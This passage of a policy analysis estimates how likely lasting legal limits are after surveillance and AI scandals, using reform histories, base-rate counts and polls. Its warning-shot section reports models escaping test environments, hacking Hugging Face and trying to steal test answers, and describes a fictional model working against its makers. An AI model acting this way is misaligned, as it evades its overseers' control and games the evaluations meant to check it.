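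In every database, the most common label was investigating the incident, and the second most common was reporting it. "Regulatory, policy and legal mandates" came third, not far behind those two, in the largest database, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), with 1,209 of 15,276 labels (7.9 percent). In a second database, AIAAIC, it came fifth, with 251 of 4,500 labels (5.6 percent).

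Because most entries have several labels, these percentages understate how many incidents involved a mandate. The researchers counted each type at most once per entry, so the OECD's 1,209 mandate labels come from 1,209 different entries. That is 27 percent of its entries with a classified response and 17 percent of all its entries. For AIAAIC the figures are 21 and 17 percent. The 17 percent figure is probably a little too low, because some of the excluded articles did not describe an AI incident.

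Even 17 percent would be far too high an estimate of how often an incident leads to a new law, because the category includes investigations by regulators, as well as fines and orders under existing laws. Ofcom's inquiry into X over the Grok images would count, for example. The researchers recorded what the news reported, including plans that might never happen, and journalists are more likely to cover a fine than a quiet engineering fix. Labeling also took judgment. Two people who independently labeled the same 300 entries chose identical sets of labels for only 81, although the model's labels matched each person's more closely than the two people's labels matched each other.

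The data are also biased in the opposite direction, because each entry relies on a single article, usually the first that the database linked to the incident, and so misses most of what governments did later. An early story about OpenAI's exit agreements could not have mentioned SB 53, which Newsom signed sixteen months afterward.

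## Why some reforms passed and others failed

The AI incident databases cover thousands of cases in little detail. Only about two dozen reforms have followed the Snowden leaks and the recent AI scandals, but their histories are detailed enough to compare. The table shows whether each reform was adopted, changed practice, and survived, which are the three tests for a lasting constraint. "Unknown" means no public evidence settles the question.

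| Reform | Date | Adopted? | Changed practice? | Bypassed or reversed? | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on bulk collection of phone records | 2015 | Yes | Yes | No public sign | In force |
| Outside lawyers and published opinions at the FISA Court | 2015 | Yes | Partly | No | In force |
| End of "about" collection | 2017 | Yes | Yes | No public sign | Still stopped |
| Expiry of the NSA's call-records power | 2020 | Yes, by lapse | No, the NSA had already stopped | No | Still lapsed |
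| Warrant requirement for Section 702 searches | Votes from 2014 | No | | | Not law |
| Court order before the FBI reads some search results | 2018 | Yes | No, the FBI ignored it | Congress repealed it in 2024 | Gone |
| Tighter FBI search rules | 2021–24 | Yes | Yes | One tool escaped them | Court approval runs to March 2027 |
| Ban on buying Americans' data | 2024 | House only | | | Not law |
| ODNI's rules on purchased data | 2024 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | A later policy replaced them |
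| Obama's directive on foreigners' data | 2014 | Yes | New procedures, effect on collection unknown | Biden's order replaced most of it | Superseded |
| Executive Order 14086 | 2022 | Yes | Unknown | Not openly | In force |
| GDPR's stricter terms | 2016 | Yes | For companies only | No | In force |
| British judges' approval of bulk interception | 2016 | Yes | Approval needed, volume unknown | No | In force |
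| French oversight of surveillance | 2015, 2021 | Yes | Unknown | Weak on interception abroad | In force |
| German council's approval of BND surveillance | 2022 | Yes | Approval needed, volume unknown | No | In force |
| Encryption by technology companies | From 2013 | Yes | Yes | Partly, by hacking and legal orders | In use |
| FCC ruling on AI voices | 2024 | Yes | Unknown | Courts may now disagree with it | In force |
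| Take It Down Act | 2025 | Yes | Unknown | No | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 2025 | Yes | Unknown | No | In force |
| EU ban on nudification tools | 2026 | Yes | Too early | Too early | In force since 2 December |
| DEFIANCE Act | 2024, 2026 | Senate only | | | Stuck in the House |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | 2025 | No | | | Pending |

Governments and companies adopted 14 of the 16 surveillance measures, or 88 percent, but that rate depends on how the measures are counted. The warrant requirement counts as one measure, although the House voted on it five times. Counting each vote separately would lower the rate to 70 percent. Only two government measures, the ban on bulk collection of phone records and the end of "about" collection, are known to have reduced what an intelligence agency collects and to have lasted.

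### Deadlines and floor votes

The expiry of Section 215 pushed the Senate to pass the USA Freedom Act in 2015, because Mitch McConnell, the majority leader, could not keep the surveillance power by doing nothing. The NSA ended "about" collection under similar pressure, since it could not continue the practice without the FISA Court's yearly approval.

Other sunsets achieved much less. Reformers failed to get a warrant requirement when Section 702 came up for renewal in 2018, 2024 and 2026. The 2026 lapse did not stop collection, and McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, reported that people on opposite sides of the dispute expected a company that challenged the continued collection to lose. The March 2020 deadline ended the call-records power, but the NSA had already given up on the program. Few people needed that renewal badly enough to accept the changes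 senators had attached, so the bill failed, along with its stronger rules for outside lawyers at the FISA Court.

Commentators disagree about why Section 702 lapsed in June 2026. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blames Trump for tying the renewal to a voting bill that he could not pass. The Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026) blames Trump's appointment of Bill Pulte, an explanation that fits the timing better. Neither explanation has much to do with searches for Americans' messages.

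Without a deadline, congressional leaders can let a popular bill die without a vote. The ban on buying Americans' data passed the House and the DEFIANCE Act passed the Senate twice, but neither got a vote in the other chamber. When there is a deadline, leaders can prevent votes on amendments by waiting until the last minute and raising the possibility of terrorist attacks, Kia Hamadanchy of the ACLU told News From The States. But House leaders allowed votes on the warrant requirement in 2018 and 2024, and it failed both times, so control of the schedule does not explain those defeats.

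### What the agencies stood to lose

The phone records program was easy to give up because it had achieved little. Section 702 is far more valuable to the agencies, but the warrant requirement would restrict only searches for Americans' communications, most of which the FBI has already stopped doing. If low value were enough to explain why reforms pass, that drop in searches should have made the warrant requirement easier to pass.

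A forecaster in June 2013 could not have known that the phone program was of little use, because the NSA was still defending it. The official reviews that showed this took place only because of the leaks.

### Courts and money

Court decisions came before the ban on bulk collection of phone records, the end of "about" collection, Biden's Executive Order 14086 and the German council. In each case, judges had withdrawn, or threatened to withdraw, a legal approval that agencies or companies relied on.

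Judges in New York have also supported a warrant requirement for Section 702 searches, but the FISA Court has rejected the argument, according to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*. Because the FISA Court approves the agencies' search rules, the FBI could continue searching without a warrant. A ruling seems to do little if it has no consequences for the agency. Reform also doesn't always require a ruling. The GDPR and the Take It Down Act passed without one, and company encryption spread without one.

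American companies risked losing business in Europe, which helps explain why they adopted encryption and why presidents issued two orders on foreigners' privacy. But Congress has not amended Section 702 to protect Europeans, even though another European ruling could disrupt the business of thousands of American companies. An executive order was an easier concession. Financial pressure also explains little about the phone program, which did not threaten the phone companies' sales in the same way.

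Two reforms clearly succeeded and there are eight candidate explanations, so many combinations would fit. The most plausible is a deadline after which the agency would lose something, together with a court that had objected to the program. Both successful reforms had this combination, and the warrant requirement never did.

### Coalitions and attacks

A drafted bill and support from both parties are poor predictors of whether a reform passes, because most of the failed reforms had both. The failed warrant requirement, for example, had text dating from 2014 and received many votes from both parties in 2024. As with the responses to deepfakes, having a draft ready better explains how quickly a reform passes than whether it passes.

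Coalitions on surveillance also change with control of the White House. Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, still wanted a warrant requirement in December 2025. By April 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), he was saying, "It's a whole different context today – 2026, not 2024". He credited the 56 changes in the 2024 law, although CyberScoop (2026) reported that supporters and critics disagreed about what the figures showed about the changes' effect. Democrats are also divided. Baratta reports that Democratic supporters of Section 702 see their party's midterm victory as bad for their priorities.

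Terrorist attacks have hurt reforms that were waiting for a vote. Fear of the Islamic State helped block the USA Freedom Act in 2014, and the Orlando shooting is probably why the warrant requirement lost its House majority in 2016. But no attack has undone a reform already in force. The NSA shut down bulk collection on schedule on 28 November 2015, fifteen days after gunmen killed 130 people in Paris.

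The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the USA Freedom Act a "Band-Aid" compared with the reforms of the 1970s. In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church exposed political surveillance of hundreds of thousands of Americans, and Congress responded by creating permanent intelligence committees and passing FISA. The Church Committee could point to identifiable victims, which Snowden's documents mostly lacked. But the FBI's improper searches had thousands of victims, and the warrant requirement still failed on a tie a year after the searches became public.

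### How strong the backlash was

Americans were divided over the surveillance from the start. In July 2013, a Pew Research Center survey found that 50 percent approved of the government's collection of phone and internet data and 44 percent disapproved, even though 63 percent believed the government was also gathering the content of communications. A month earlier, 48 percent had approved and 47 percent had disapproved.

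Opposition grew over the following months. By January, 53 percent disapproved and 40 percent approved, according to Pew Research Center (2014). But half had heard nothing about the changes Obama had just proposed, and another 41 percent had heard only a little.

Pew also asked whether people worried more that antiterrorism policies went too far in restricting civil liberties or not far enough in protecting the country. In 2013, 47 percent chose too far and 35 percent not far enough. By September 2014, little more than a year later, the figures had reversed to 35 and 50 percent (quoted by emptywheel). HeraldNet's *Libertarian mood in GOP wanes as terror fears rise* linked the change among Republicans to fear of terrorism. In December 2015, after the attacks in Paris and San Bernardino, Pew Research Center (2015) found 28 percent choosing too far and 56 percent not far enough. These answers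 don't show that people had come to like the NSA's programs, because someone can dislike phone-records collection and still want more protection from terrorism.

Opinion did not predict votes in the House well.

| House vote to restrict surveillance | Earlier Pew result: too far / not far enough | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| July 2013, phone records | 2013: 47% / 35% | Failed, 205–217 |
| June 2014, Section 702 searches | 2013: 47% / 35% | Passed, 293–123 |
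| 2015, Section 702 searches | September 2014: 35% / 50% | Passed, 255–174 |
| June 2016, Section 702 searches | December 2015: 28% / 56% | Failed, 198–222 |

If members of Congress had followed the more common poll answer, the 2013 and 2015 votes would have gone the other way. The polls therefore matched two of the four votes, no better than chance, although four votes on two different proposals are a weak test. The parties did not match their voters closely either. In spring 2014, according to the Pew Research Center, Republicans were more likely to disapprove of the NSA's collection than to approve, while Democrats were divided. Yet in July 2013, 57 percent of House Democrats had voted to stop the phone program, compared with 41 percent of Republicans.

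People also changed their behavior, though mostly in small ways. *Americans' Privacy Strategies Post-Snowden* (Shelton, Rainie and Madden, 2015) reports that 30 percent of 475 adults surveyed between November 2014 and January 2015 had taken at least one step to hide information from the government, with a margin of error of 5.6 points. The most common step was changing social media privacy settings, which hides posts from other users but does not stop the government from ordering the company to hand them over. About three-quarters either had not considered encrypting their email or did not know the tools existed.

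Two studies cited by IAPP measured people's behavior instead of asking them about it. One found that Google searches for sensitive terms, such as "dirty bomb" or "divorce lawyer", fell by 5 percent after the leaks. The other, by Jon Penney, found a 20 to 30 percent drop in views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles. Other changes around June 2013 could have contributed to such a drop. People who are afraid to read about a subject also don't necessarily put pressure on Congress.

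### Predicting laws from news coverage

Sheshadri, Hang and Singh (2018), in *Framing Matters*, tried to predict legislation from news coverage. They collected articles on several topics from *The New York Times* and *The Guardian*. For each year, they measured the number of articles, how positive or negative the articles were, and how similar their wording was. A sudden event such as the Snowden leaks produces many similar articles at once. Of the 72 surveillance articles they found from 2014, 67 were about Snowden.

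Their model uses the size of each measure's change from one year to the next, whether up or down. It estimates how common such changes are in years with and without legislation, combines the three measures as if they were independent, and classifies each year as one with or without legislation. To test it, they left out one case at a time, trained the model on the others, and checked its prediction for the one left out. On surveillance, it was right for 13 of 14 years.

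The 95 percent confidence interval for that result is wide, from about 69 to 99 percent. If only 2013 to 2015 counted as years with legislation, always answering "no" would have been right 11 times out of 14, or 79 percent, which is well inside that range. Results on other topics varied. The model got five of seven years right for a 2011 Facebook data leak.

The test was also easier than real forecasting, because the model could use data from 2014 and 2015 to classify 2013. Debates in Congress generate news, so the legislation probably caused some of the coverage. The years after 2013 all followed the same scandal, so they are not independent cases. The paper also describes 2003 to 2013 as a quiet period, although Congress created Section 702 in 2008.

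More importantly, the model does not predict whether a reform will pass. The researchers counted laws that legislators debated, enacted or amended, so a year full of failed bills could count as a successful prediction. Every vote on the warrant requirement would improve the model's score, even though none changed the law.

### Whether reform would have come anyway

At a news conference on 9 August 2013, Obama said he had called for a review of surveillance before the leaks, in a speech that May. He conceded that Snowden had "triggered a much more rapid and passionate response", but thought the country would have reached the same place without him. Some evidence supports him, since the NSA had already stopped collecting email metadata in bulk and the oversight board was working when the leaks began.

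But Congress went further than Obama had proposed. In the same news conference, he called the phone program and Section 702 "worth preserving" and proposed more oversight and transparency (The American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference*, 2013). The USA Freedom Act ended bulk collection. The Observer-Reporter noted that his national security team had also said it never intended to tell Americans about the programs. A public debate seems unlikely to have started unless someone disclosed them.

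Timothy Edgar's experience as a privacy official is the best evidence against Obama, because he had direct access to the people who could have changed the programs. He writes in Brookings' *Beyond Snowden* that efforts to start a public discussion were largely frustrated by top officials' decisions to keep mass surveillance secret. He has no obvious reason to flatter Snowden, since he thinks some of the leaks damaged national security and is admitting that his own approach achieved less.

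Before the leaks, the courts were also an unlikely route to reform. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their communications. The leaked Verizon order gave later plaintiffs the evidence they needed to sue over phone records.

Even without the leaks, some of the other reforms, such as the French and British laws and the GDPR, would probably have passed in some form. The NSA might also have quietly dropped the phone program because of its cost. But Congress would probably not have banned bulk collection, and a later administration could have restarted it in secret.

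## Forecasting the response to an AI scandal

Snowden's leaks made the ban on bulk collection of phone records possible, but most of the other limits proposed afterward either failed or had no clear effect on what the agencies collect. Forecasters can use this history to set a starting probability that a proposed reform will succeed after an AI scandal, although the number depends heavily on what they count as an attempt and as a success.

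### Counting the attempts

Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for this in the eighteenth century. If something has succeeded *s* times in *n* attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). The rule assumes that the attempts are independent and that every success rate from 0 to 100 percent seemed equally likely beforehand. In effect, it adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so six failures in a row give an estimate of 1/8, or 12.5 percent, instead of zero.

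Of the eleven US government measures to limit surveillance since 2013, nine took effect, so the rule gives 10/13, or 77 percent. But those nine include presidential orders and agencies' own rules, whose effect on collection is mostly unknown. Only the ban on bulk collection and the end of "about" collection have clearly reduced what an agency gathers and remained in effect. Counting only those two as successes lowers the estimate to 3/13, or 23 percent.

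Fourteen proposals to limit surveillance reached a floor vote in the House or Senate, not counting attempts to block new powers and the minor safeguards in the 2026 bills. Congress enacted three: the USA Freedom Act of 2015, the 2018 court-order rule that the FBI ignored, and the 2024 rules on FBI searches. Six of the eleven failures were votes on the warrant requirement. The other five were the Amash amendment of 2013, the first USA Freedom Act, two proposals during the failed renewal of 2020, and the ban on buying Americans' data.

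Deadlines make a large difference. Eight of the fourteen votes took place when a surveillance power was about to expire or had just expired, including all three on proposals that became law.

After a scandal, though, a forecaster needs a success rate per scandal, not per vote. Nine US scandals are old enough to show whether Congress limited the exposed conduct by law within two years. It did so after Snowden's leaks (with three days to spare), after the 2023 disclosure of the FBI's improper searches, and after the school deepfakes of 2023. It did not do so after:

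- the Church Committee's revelations of 1975, since FISA took three years
- the first sexual deepfakes in 2017
- the errors in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page
- the 2020 reports that the military was buying location data
- the fake Biden call
- OpenAI's exit agreements

| Attempts counted | What counts as success | Record | Laplace estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US measures since 2013 | Adopted | 9 of 11 | 77% |
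| US measures since 2013 | Clearly reduced collection and lasted | 2 of 11 | 23% |
| Votes in Congress | Became law | 3 of 14 | 25% |
| Votes with a power expiring | Became law | 3 of 8 | 40% |
| Votes with no power expiring | Became law | 0 of 6 | 12.5% |
| Votes, with the six on the warrant requirement counted as one | Became law | 3 of 9 | 36% |
| US scandals | Federal law within two years | 3 of 9 | 36% |

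These figures look more precise than they are because the fourteen votes involved many of the same legislators, agencies and arguments. If their outcomes had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, they would provide about as much information as two independent cases. Applying Laplace's rule to two cases with the same success rate raises the estimate from 25 to 36 percent. The estimate rises only because having fewer cases leaves it closer to the rule's starting point of 50 percent, which is far too optimistic for Congress, where most bills die.

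The list of scandals is also biased because it includes only those that people still remember. Including the forgotten ones would lower the rate. Overall, the counts support a starting estimate of 10 to 40 percent for the chance of a federal law within two years.

### How AI differs from surveillance

The lack of expiring powers probably lowers the estimate most. Unlike Section 702 collection, agencies' use of AI does not depend on a law that expires, and US companies do not need a federal license to build AI models. Reformers could try to add limits to the annual bills that fund the military, but negotiators removed the warrant requirement from two of those bills.

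A scandal is also more likely to lead to a restrictive law if a company did wrong than if a government agency did, because officials who restrain their own agency lose a tool and have to admit a mistake. But companies can lobby, and some of the largest AI developers now supply the Pentagon, which gives officials a reason to protect them.

Secrecy has mixed effects. Employees who leak from an AI company usually risk money instead of prison, and outsiders can test a public product, so more scandals should come to light and it should be easier to check whether a limit works. But some incidents stay within a company's own systems, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, relays a warning from Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research that companies face less pressure to disclose these. An agency that runs AI on classified networks is even harder to monitor, so secrecy lowers the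 estimate for agencies.

Visible victims make a policy response more likely, as they did with the school deepfakes, but in a profiling case they would raise the chance only slightly. Most people would never learn that an agency had profiled them, and thousands of known victims of the FBI's searches were not enough to bring about a warrant requirement.

The estimate is higher for companies because state legislatures can act while Congress argues. Stix and Maas (2021) write in *Bridging the Gap* that high-profile incidents drove much early AI policy. Two of their three examples are state laws, one regulating AI in video job interviews and the other requiring bots to identify themselves. States have much less power over federal agencies, although they could stop data brokers from selling their residents' records.

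The speed of AI development makes a legal limit less likely to last. After the 2013 disclosures, Congress took almost two years to end bulk collection of phone records, and an AI company may replace its models several times in that time. A law that names a particular technique could soon be out of date, while one that bans a result, such as sexual images of real people made without their consent, should last longer. Faster development also brings more scandals, and each is another chance to pass a law. If each scandal had an independent 5 percent chance of leading to a federal law, ten scandals would have about a 40 percent chance of leading to at least one.

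Rivalry with China makes any rule that would slow AI development less likely. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted a slowdown on the grounds that China would gain an advantage. In a 2025 interview, Vice President JD Vance said he did not know whether the US government could pause even if AI seemed to be getting out of control, because China might not pause too. Fear of terrorism also hurt surveillance reform, but it rose and fell with attacks, while the rivalry with China is constant. The rivalry should matter less for a ban on profiling Americans, which would not stop anyone from building better models.

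### If an agency profiled citizens

Suppose that in February 2027 someone leaks documents showing that a federal agency bought location and browsing records on millions of Americans and used a language model to score how likely each person was to join a protest.

The chance of a congressional hearing within six months of the scandal is about 95 percent. Members of both parties have complained about how agencies use Americans' data, and hearings are easy to arrange. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude model to automate most of the work in several attacks, and Congress held a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing, according to *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026).

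An executive order limiting the practice within two years is much less likely. Five of the nine scandals involved government agencies, and presidents responded to two of them with such orders, Gerald Ford in 1976 and Barack Obama in 2014. Laplace's rule gives 3/7, or 43 percent. But this president would be restricting his own administration, and he has already rescinded Biden's safeguards for AI in national security, so about 25 percent seems reasonable.

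Congress's record on the same five scandals also implies a 43 percent chance of a federal statute within two years. However, both successes came when a surveillance power was about to expire, and none of the six proposals without that advantage succeeded. Trump could also veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. These obstacles lower the estimate to about 15 percent. If Congress has still not renewed Section 702 when the leak appears, reformers could attach a limit on profiling to the renewal, since collection can continue only until 17 March 2027. That might double the chance to 30 percent.

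The chance that an effective limit still exists ten years after the leak is about 10 percent. Only two of the US surveillance statutes are old enough to judge. The ban on bulk collection held, but the FBI ignored the 2018 court-order rule. By Laplace's rule, the next statute has a 50 percent chance of holding, which the speed of AI development might reduce to 40 percent. Since the chance of a statute is 15 percent, the chance of one that lasts is 6 percent. An executive order is more likely than a statute, but a later president can cancel it and its effect may be unknown, so it adds 2 or 3 points. The courts might add 2 points by requiring a warrant for purchased data.

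Stix and Maas's third example, from Britain, is a more hopeful precedent. The Home Office used an algorithm to sort visa applications and abandoned it in 2020 after campaigners took the government to court. But those campaigners knew about the algorithm and could sue over it, whereas Americans whom an agency profiled in secret would probably struggle to prove that it had harmed them.

### If a company did the same

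If the leak instead shows a company scoring people in the same way and selling the results, the chance of a hearing is still high, at about 85 percent, but the chance of an executive order falls to about 5 percent. Presidents have less direct power over a private business than over their own agencies, and regulators could investigate without an order.

Four of the nine scandals involved private wrongdoers, and one of those four led to a federal statute within two years, so Laplace's rule gives 2/6, or 33 percent. That statute, the Take It Down Act, had few opponents. Data brokers and advertisers would fight a ban on profiling because it would threaten their business, so 10 percent seems more realistic. This is slightly lower than the estimate for a scandal involving an agency, because a leak about an agency would make Congress worry about its own government, and because Congress might be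 able to attach a limit to a Section 702 bill.

The states make the biggest difference. At least one state passed a relevant law within two years of each of three AI scandals: the first sexual deepfakes, the school deepfakes and OpenAI's exit agreements. Three successes out of three give an 80 percent chance of a state law after the next scandal, which falls to about 70 percent because Congress might override state AI laws. The company involved would probably also change its practice quickly, as OpenAI did within a week and X did within about three weeks. Those two cases out of two give a 75 percent chance of a quick change.

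| Outcome | Federal agency | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional hearing within six months | 95% | 85% |
| Executive order limiting the practice within two years | 25% | 5% |
| Federal statute limiting the practice within two years | 15% | 10% |
| State law limiting the practice within two years | States cannot directly bind the agency | 70% |
| Wrongdoer announces a change within a month | 40% | 75% |
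| Effective limit still in place after ten years | 10% | 25% |

The 25 percent chance of a lasting limit on a company comes mostly from the states. No state AI law is old enough to show how well such laws last, so the 30 percent chance that one would still work after ten years is an assumption. Multiplying that by 70 percent gives 21 percent, and the possibility of a federal statute adds about 4 points. The 40 percent chance that an agency would announce a change is the weakest figure in the table. Agencies have sometimes tightened their own rules after a disclosure, but the NSA defended its phone program for months.

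All these figures are judgments, and someone starting with the same counts could reasonably halve or double the smaller ones. But no plausible adjustment would eliminate the gap between a 95 percent chance of a hearing and a 10 percent chance of a lasting limit.

### Nuclear accidents, the ozone hole and COVID-19

Writers on AI policy more often compare AI with nuclear power, the environment and pandemics than with surveillance. These comparisons can give much higher success rates. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists twelve events that activists used to argue that a technology was dangerous. It links nine of them to new or stricter regulation or to large shutdowns. The nine include the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated. By Laplace's rule, nine out of twelve gives an estimated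 success rate of 71 percent.

That rate is much too high to apply to a new scandal. AI Impacts, a research group, was collecting events that had influenced policy, so its list would have left out most events that changed nothing. Some cases also share an outcome. The Tuskegee study and the Willowbrook hepatitis study both led to the National Research Act of 1974, and the list links both mad cow disease and Dolly the cloned sheep to Europe's resistance to genetically modified crops. Neither mad cow disease nor Dolly had much to do with those crops, so a scare can lead to lasting rules on something that did not cause it.

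The newsletter that applied Kingdon's scheme to disasters lists five conditions that make an international agreement more likely: an established institution that can draft one, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, governments with similar interests, and a solution ready to use. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 released very little radiation, and none of the harm crossed a border. US regulators tightened their rules, but no treaty followed. The American nuclear industry also set up a body to inspect plants and compare their performance, and the industry copied it worldwide after Chernobyl.

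Chernobyl and the ozone hole met all five conditions, and governments signed treaties within two years of each.

COVID-19 was far deadlier, but it led to a weaker response. The World Health Organization already existed, but governments disagreed about where the virus came from, and rivalry between the United States and China made cooperation harder. Member states agreed on a pandemic treaty in 2025 after more than three years of talks. The treaty has no direct means of enforcement, and the United States did not join.

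The comparison concludes that an AI disaster may not readily lead to an international agreement, because AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency and its harms can be hard to trace. It recommends building institutions before a crisis and predicts narrow responses to particular incidents in the meantime. The response to the breach of Australia's Medicare portal fits this prediction well. The harm crossed a border and the cause was clear, but the result so far is a planned Australian law and some non-binding declarations.

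These cases are a better guide to treaties than to the profiling example, which mainly concerns domestic law. For domestic law, Three Mile Island is the most useful of the four. The United States already had a nuclear regulator that could demand changes without waiting for Congress, but it has no equivalent for AI. A forecaster who starts from nuclear accidents should therefore lower the estimate.

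### The dispute over warning shots

People who worry about advanced AI often hope for a "warning shot", an event that makes the danger plain before a catastrophe. Many thought they had one in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reported that the models were trying to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Reuters' sources said OpenAI did not notice until after the FBI had been told, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

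Politicians reacted quickly. On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that the company preserve its records. Altman had spent part of the previous week in Washington lobbying for the quick release of the model that did the hacking.

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes several earlier incidents that drew far less attention than the one in July. Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. In April, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had escaped a test environment and posted on public web pages, but the details were deep in a 244-page document. The article suggests that the July incident attracted attention partly because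 the companies themselves emphasized it. This seems plausible because the Mexican breach probably did more harm and got less coverage. But the July attack was also unusual because the model found and used a previously unknown software flaw.

Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about AI going rogue steers regulators toward the wrong fixes. Companies do have a commercial interest in making their models sound powerful, which is a good reason for regulators to examine the testing arrangements as well as the model.

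Advocates of halting the most advanced AI development are more pessimistic in a 2026 framework. They argue that an event will produce an adequate response only if it is likely, comes early enough for governments to act, and is visceral, sudden and unexpected. People also have to blame AI for it and turn against AI development. A workable policy has to be ready too, although the advocates do not grade events on this.

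They apply these tests to several kinds of disaster. A pandemic that someone started with AI's help would be horrifying, but investigators might never prove that AI was involved, and people would want more AI to develop vaccines. Attacks on power or water systems would be easier to link to AI, but the public might get used to them, and the obvious response would be to buy AI defenses. Military uses might lead rival governments to invest more in AI. They conclude that there may never be a warning shot that produces an adequate response, and that governments should therefore act now.

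Checklists like this tend to make success look unlikely. An event with a 70 percent chance of passing each of seven independent tests would have only an 8 percent chance of passing them all. But these tests are not independent, because a sudden and visceral event is also more likely to turn people against AI. The standard in the framework is also whether an event would prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which is much harder than passing a law. Snowden's leaks caused little visible harm and would probably have failed the viscerality test, but they still led to the USA Freedom Act.

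Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, opposes waiting for warning shots. She considers it callous to hope for a disaster, and expects people to misunderstand one unless campaigners have already taught them what it would mean. In her example, an AI system that controls hospital equipment kills thousands of intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a software update, and the public has moved on by the time investigators find the real cause.

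The response to Snowden partly supports her argument. Civil liberties groups had been suing over surveillance for years before 2013, so they understood the leaked court order immediately and could explain it to others. But campaigners can't tell from her argument what to prepare. Others in AI safety want to decide in advance which events should trigger which responses, partly because people reason badly in a crisis and partly because governments find it easier to respond to a failure than to a prediction. Some would keep finished proposals ready for when politicians are paying attention.

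Preparing a text in advance seems the most useful advice for getting a quick response, although having one ready was not enough to win a warrant requirement. Supporters of preparation acknowledge that people who have spent years waiting for a warning shot may exaggerate an ambiguous incident, and that the public may then take the next one less seriously.

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes such a leak. Its lead author is Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. In October 2027, a whistleblower gives *The New York Times* an internal memo warning that the most advanced model of a fictional company, OpenBrain, may be working against its makers. Congress sends out subpoenas, European leaders demand a pause, and 20 percent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House expands its contract with the company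 to create a joint oversight committee, then tells the public that it has the company under control.

The story is fiction, so it is not evidence of what would happen, but it is meant to be plausible at each step, and the response it describes fits the estimates above fairly well. Congress investigates at once but passes no new statute in the month after the leak, and the executive branch acts through an arrangement it can change. The company's managers also argue against stopping because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The scenario has one ending in which the committee decides to slow down and another in which it does not.

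### What the polls are worth

Americans are much less divided about AI than they were about the NSA in 2013. In September 2026, 64 percent of 2,140 adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Among Democrats, 76 percent thought it was developing too fast, as did 54 percent of Republicans. Ortutay and Sanders report that about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

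Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll published the same month, found even broader support for regulation, with 86 percent in favor of requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. It also found that 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked what worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. This difference should help a campaign against profiling more than one against runaway AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that majorities expect AI to put their personal information at risk.

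But a forecaster cannot tell from a large majority in the polls when a law will pass. Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. Because that share has hardly changed since 2023, it cannot explain why Congress passed the Take It Down Act and let other AI bills die.

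Even the incidents of summer 2026 seem to have had little effect on general attitudes toward AI. In September, Quinnipiac found that 53 percent of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March.

How much people care about an issue probably predicts the policy response better than what they think of it. Jain's (2026) *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Only about 2 percent did both, since 25 percent expected extinction and did not name AI. Voters who thought extinction likely were barely more inclined than other voters to treat AI as a priority. The poll ran from 29 May to 3 June, before the Hugging Face hack, so the share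 of voters naming AI may have risen since.

Salience matters most when a bill has powerful opponents. The Take It Down Act passed without AI being a top issue because few people wanted to defend fake nudes. A ban on profiling would face resistance from agencies or data brokers, and legislators would need to believe voters would punish them for giving in. The 20 percent in *AI 2027* who name AI as the single most important problem would probably be enough to worry them, but 6 percent naming it among their top two issues is probably not.

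Voters also disagree about who should act. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that 65 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. But when Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 28 percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments and 24 percent Congress. AP-NORC found that 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well, so neither has an obvious electoral reason to lead.

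The polls might justify adding two points to the estimate for a federal statute against a company, but they do not justify changing the estimate for an agency, because none of the questions were about whether the government itself should stop using AI on its citizens.
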